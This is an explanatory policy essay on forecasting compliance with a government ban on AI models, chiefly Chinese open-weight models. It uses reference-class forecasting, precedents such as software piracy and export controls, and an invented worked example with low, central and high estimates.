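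For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students looked for these documents on the websites of 391 employers. They found audit results from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%). Some of the other employers did not use such tools, and others could decide for themselves that their tools fell outside the law, which applies only if the software plays a large enough part in the decision. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the firm is hiding something or has nothing to report, so the true noncompliance rate among the 391 could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 95%.

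A ban on an AI model would create the same difficulty if it applied only to certain uses and let each firm judge whether its own use was covered. A government could avoid much of this difficulty by making every firm file a statement, even those that believe they are exempt. Regulators could then count the firms that failed to file and inspect a random sample of the rest to estimate how many had told the truth.

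## Turning past rates into a forecast

The United States has not banned private firms from using Chinese models, so a forecaster has to start with what firms did under other rules and then adjust for the ways an AI ban differs.

This method is called reference-class forecasting. The forecaster looks at how similar finished cases turned out, and only then considers what is special about the new one. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed it as a remedy for over-optimism, and planners of large construction projects have been its main users. *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) gives a railway example in which, based on past projects, planners would have to add 40% to their first cost estimate for an even chance of staying within budget, and 68% for a 90% chance. The method therefore gives a range as well as a middle value, which is useful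 to a government that worries more about a bad outcome than an average one.

### Whether the method works

According to Flyvbjerg's *From Nobel Prize to project management*, Britain has required reference-class forecasting for major projects since 2003, and the American Planning Association endorsed it in 2005. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) studied 107 major projects and found that the average overrun fell from 38% to 5% after the method was introduced. This suggests that the estimates became more accurate. It does not show that the projects became cheaper, because a project with a bigger budget is less likely to exceed it even if it costs just as much to build.

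Cantarelli and colleagues reviewed 61 papers on the method and found mostly favourable but mixed results. Iceland's road authority already made good estimates, so it had little reason to adopt the method. The method brought no improvement on one Danish megaproject, and the researcher attributed this to the competing interests of the people producing the estimates.

The method also seems to help with political questions. In four years of forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US government, volunteers who received up to an hour of training were 6–12% more accurate than those who received none. Of the principles taught, using comparison classes was most clearly linked to accuracy. Language models gained less. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports that when four models from 2024 were told to start from a base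 rate, their error score fell by 0.011, from a typical level of about 0.21. That change was too small to rule out chance.

A forecaster of AI bans has only a handful of loosely similar rules to compare, far fewer than the completed projects available to railway planners. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"* distinguishes a true reference class from an analogy, which has fewer cases and weaker similarities, and warns against extending the good reputation of reference-class forecasting to weaker methods. By that standard, comparing an AI ban with software piracy is an analogy. It may still be the best starting point available, but readers should not expect it to be as accurate as a railway budget.

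### One firm belongs to many classes

A forecast of a firm's compliance depends on which group of firms it is based on. A small American payments company could belong to at least three of the groups in the older records. In the United States, 15% of software installations were unlicensed, while in the financial industry worldwide the rate was 25%. Among firms that handle payment cards, almost 86% failed at least one requirement of the security standard.

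Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hájek's *The reference class problem is your problem too* argues that versions of it affect all the main interpretations of probability, not just the frequency interpretation with which it is usually associated. A forecaster can't avoid it by calling the estimate a personal judgement.

The reference class problem is less serious when forecasting the behavior of thousands of firms than of one. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem when someone makes many predictions at once, although they cannot solve it for an individual case. These tools need data on the outcomes of many similar cases, which do not yet exist for AI bans. For now, the practical answer is to try several plausible classes and see how much the forecast changes.

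### How the older rules compare with a ban

Of the encryption rules, the table uses the one that required banks to keep business messages, because it is most like an employer's ban on a chatbot.

| | Software licences | Export controls on chips | Message rules at banks | Data-protection law | Ban on an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must obey | Every user | Sellers and resellers | Firms, through their staff | Most firms with personal data | Every user |
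| How visible a breach is | Low, unless the program contacts its maker | Low until someone traces the goods | Low unless inspectors examine phones | High on websites, low inside firms | Low |
| Whether a few suppliers control access | Partly | Yes | No | Partly, for consent notices | No, once copies spread |
| Gain from cheating | The licence fee | Profit or computing power | Convenience | Advertising income | Lower costs or better results |
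| Usual penalty | Paying for the licences | Often none, but prosecution in some large cases | A fine and an outside review | A letter, rarely a fine | Not yet known |
| Legal substitutes | Paid or free programs | Weaker or rented chips | Approved messaging tools | Advertising without tracking | Usually other models |

Software licensing is the closest precedent for a ban on an open-weight model. A copy of either keeps working whether or not its use is allowed, and, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes, there is generally no way to monitor open-weight models centrally.

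The best precedents for an order to withdraw a hosted model are Anthropic's response in June 2026 and the large software companies that obeyed the encryption export limits. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls work only at the right chokepoints, and that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights.

The chip controls are a better guide to a provider's refusal to serve certain customers, and the banks' messaging rules are a better guide to an employer's ban on a chatbot. For a long list of duties imposed on contractors, data-protection law and the payment-card standard are more useful than any record of outright defiance.

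### A procedure for making the forecast

1. Define the ban, the date of the forecast and what counts as a breach. Choose whether to count firms, machines or use according to what the ban is for.
2. Divide the population into groups that face different pressures: providers, large supervised firms, smaller firms, foreign firms, and employees who disobey their employers.
3. Choose a starting rate for each group from the record that fits it best, and check what that rate counts.
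4. Correct for undetected violations, but only if the starting rate counts violators who were caught.
5. Adjust for the value of the banned model compared with the tool in the older record.
6. Add up the groups and state a range.

Dividing the population is hard when it is unclear which firms use the model. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), reporting on a joint investigation with the House committee on China, found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy but much of this use is hard to track. According to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), officials have discussed making companies such as Airbnb, whose customer-service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen model, disclose this on their websites. Such a rule would give forecasters a partial list of users, though firms that planned to hide their use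 under a ban might not disclose it either.

A forecaster can easily correct for undetected violations twice. The 10% rate of securities fraud at large listed companies already includes undetected fraud, so dividing it by the one-third probability of detection would wrongly give 30%. BSA's piracy rates don't need this correction either, because they estimate all unlicensed copies.

Adjusting for value can also count the gain from breaking the rule twice. The piracy rate already reflects the money people saved by copying software, so the forecaster should adjust only for how much more or less a firm would gain by keeping the AI model than people gained by copying software. The expected-penalty model gives the direction of the adjustment but not its size, which the forecaster has to judge.

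### An invented example

Suppose a government bans an open-weight model that 10,000 firms use, and a forecaster wants to know how many will still use it a year later. A firm is in breach if it still runs the model with its managers' knowledge. Employees who secretly keep a copy don't put the firm in breach, but their requests to the model count towards total use. Every number about the ban is invented, but some of the starting rates come from the older records.

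For large supervised firms, the forecaster starts from the 10% rate of securities fraud and halves it to 5%, because good legal models are available and these firms have licences and contracts to lose. For smaller firms, the forecaster starts from the 15% software piracy rate in the United States. Unlike a firm caught with pirated software, a firm that breaches the ban can't settle by buying a licence, so it has more reason to hide the breach. But it can also switch to a free legal model. The forecaster assumes these two differences cancel out and leaves the rate at 15%. That rate is a share of installations rather than firms, so applying it to firms adds another source of error.

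Software piracy rates abroad range from 15% to well over half, so the forecaster estimates that 40% of foreign firms would disobey the ban, with a wide range around that figure. Cloud platforms and software suppliers are few and visible, and large providers' past compliance suggests that nearly all of them would obey.

| Group | Firms using the model before the ban | Share of use before the ban | Firms still using it (low, central, high) |
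|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud platforms and software suppliers | 100 | 40% | 1%, 2%, 5% |
| Large supervised firms | 900 | 25% | 2%, 5%, 15% |
| Smaller firms | 8,000 | 20% | 5%, 15%, 40% |
| Foreign firms that the ban covers | 1,000 | 15% | 15%, 40%, 70% |

In the central case, 2 + 45 + 1,200 + 400 = 1,647 firms still use the model. The forecaster calculates the remaining use by multiplying each group's share of earlier use by its rate of disobedience, which gives 0.8 + 1.25 + 3 + 6 = 11.05% of the original volume. This assumes the firms in breach are average users for their group and use the model as much as before. Secret use by employees adds another 1% (range 0.2% to 3%).

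| Forecast after one year | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms still using the model | 6% | 16% | 40% |
| Use, compared with the volume before the ban | 4% | 12% | 27% |

The share of firms depends mostly on the smaller ones, because there are so many of them. Raising their rate from 5% to 40%, while keeping the other groups' rates at their central values, raises the total from 8% to 36%. Varying any other group's rate changes the total by at most six percentage points.

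The remaining use depends most on how heavily the disobedient firms use the model. If they use it twice as much as their group's average, total use after the ban is 23% of its old level instead of 12%. If they use it half as much, it is between 6% and 7%. Heavier use is quite plausible, since firms that depend on the model have the most reason to keep it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) also notes that the largest open-weight models take considerable resources and expertise to run, so most of the illegal use of such a model might be at a few well-equipped firms.

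A single supplier could also make the forecast wrong. The central forecast includes only 0.8 percentage points for all suppliers together, but if one cloud platform handled 15% of all use and refused to obey, it alone would add 15 points. The forecaster should report this possibility separately, because an average would not show it.

The low and high columns assume that every group turns out unusually obedient or unusually disobedient at once. This would be unlikely if the groups were independent, but weak enforcement would probably raise all their rates together. When Epoch AI estimated chip smuggling in three parts of 2025, it built a shared random factor into its simulation, because adding up independent estimates would have made the range for the year too narrow. A forecaster could do the same for the groups in this example.

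### Updating the forecast after inspections

The first inspections after a ban should change the forecast. Cantarelli and colleagues describe several ways to combine a reference class with newer evidence. In a simulation they describe, the combination had a smaller error than either source alone. A simple way to combine them is to treat the starting rate as if it came from a certain number of earlier inspections.

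Suppose the forecaster treats the 15% rate for smaller firms as if it came from 40 inspections that found six breaches. Inspectors then visit 60 smaller firms at random and find 21 in breach. The new estimate is (6 + 21) ÷ (40 + 60), or 27%. A forecaster who trusts the piracy comparison less might count it as only ten inspections, which would raise the estimate to about 32%. The method works only if inspectors choose firms at random and rarely miss a copy. If they visit only firms they already suspect, the estimate will be too high.

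### Biases in the older records

Many of the figures come from organisations with a stake in the result. BSA's members sell software, noyb campaigns for privacy, and several surveys of shadow AI come from companies that sell tools to control it. All of them have a reason to prefer high rates of non-compliance. Nvidia has a reason to play down smuggling, and the British data-protection regulator was reporting on the success of its own campaign. A forecaster cannot correct for this by halving all their figures, because some may be accurate. When economists checked BSA's rates against Microsoft's data, Japan's looked far too high, but Israel's and South Korea's looked about right.

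People also tend to study rules that are failing. Journalists investigate smuggled chips, but few researchers would set out to confirm that firms follow an undisputed rule. The payment-card assessments are less prone to this bias because assessors check every requirement each year, including those that most firms meet. A forecaster who picks only well-known scandals will probably expect too much disobedience, although undiscovered violations make compliance look higher than it is.

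Many rates also combine minor breaches with serious ones. Dyck and colleagues estimate that 41% of large listed American companies misrepresent their financial reports in an average year, excluding simple clerical errors, but that only 10% commit securities fraud. A forecast of deliberate defiance of an AI ban should start nearer 10%. The 41% figure is more relevant to whether firms would keep accurate records of the models they use.

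People can also manipulate the choice of class. Cantarelli and colleagues report a concern that sponsors of construction projects may submit low first estimates because they know the method will raise them later. An opponent of an AI ban could cite the 86% of firms that failed the payment-card standard, while a supporter could cite the 2.1% of big British websites that still failed the regulator's tests. One safeguard is to list the features of the ban that matter, and choose classes that share them, before looking up any rates.

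### How much evasion a ban can survive

A ban meant to slow the general use of a model can work despite a fair amount of cheating. If use falls to 20% of its old level, the ban has achieved most of its aim. The same may be true of a ban meant mainly to prevent dependence on a foreign supplier, as long as the remaining users do not include power companies or other essential firms.

Keeping one dangerous capability away from everyone is much harder. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that a new open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu can, without human help, build complete tools for breaking into computers at a level comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, that level of capability had seemed too dangerous for general release. The comparison comes from an American AI developer that may have a commercial interest in making it, but the US standards institute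 NIST also rated Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity. The committee says that anyone could remove the model's safeguards with computing power costing a few thousand dollars.

Even a compliance rate that sounds excellent is far too low for this purpose. For the government to be 90% confident that none of 10,000 firms will let such a model reach an attacker, each firm's independent chance of doing so must be no more than about one in 95,000. Even perfect obedience by firms might not help, because criminals can download the model themselves. A ban on American firms' use of DeepSeek would not have stopped the attacker who, according to public reports that the committee cites, broke into several large South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026 with a freely available Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

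A government might still settle for making attacks less common. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that removing a model from hosting websites is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, though determined ones can still find copies. The government would then need to forecast how many potential attackers would give up, and the compliance rate of ordinary firms would help little with that estimate.

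### Whether AI is too different

One argument for these comparisons is that the same kinds of managers, lawyers and engineers would decide whether to obey as in the past cases. They would weigh similar risks, and most would work for firms already subject to software licences and privacy law. People also tend to exaggerate how unusual their own case is. Flyvbjerg, whose work Cantarelli and colleagues review, argues that reference classes help most with projects that an organisation has never attempted, because optimism can distort those estimates the most.

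On the other side, the House Homeland Security Committee argues that AI is harder to remove than earlier foreign technology. A radio from the Chinese company Huawei stays on its tower until somebody takes it down, while a firm can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. But the committee also treats Huawei as a precedent. Small and rural phone companies kept buying its equipment after a congressional warning in 2012, because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. Those companies ignored a warning rather than a ban, so the episode is better evidence of the appeal of cheap technology than of whether firms would obey a ban.

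Political support can differ even where the technical problems look alike. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews proposals to model AI institutions on nuclear ones. Critics of these proposals say that the world has no consensus on the dangers of AI comparable to the reaction to the bombing of Hiroshima, and that international nuclear inspectors have had trouble with enforcement. If many engineers thought a ban on AI models was pointless, it could meet more resistance than an older rule did.

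These are good reasons to use wide ranges, but not to ignore the older records, since the alternative is usually a guess based on no records. Someone who thinks AI is different should be able to say which part of the forecast changes and by how much. In the invented example, a critic might argue that renamed copies are so hard to find that 25% of smaller firms would keep the model, instead of 15%. The forecast for all firms would then rise from 16% to 24%.
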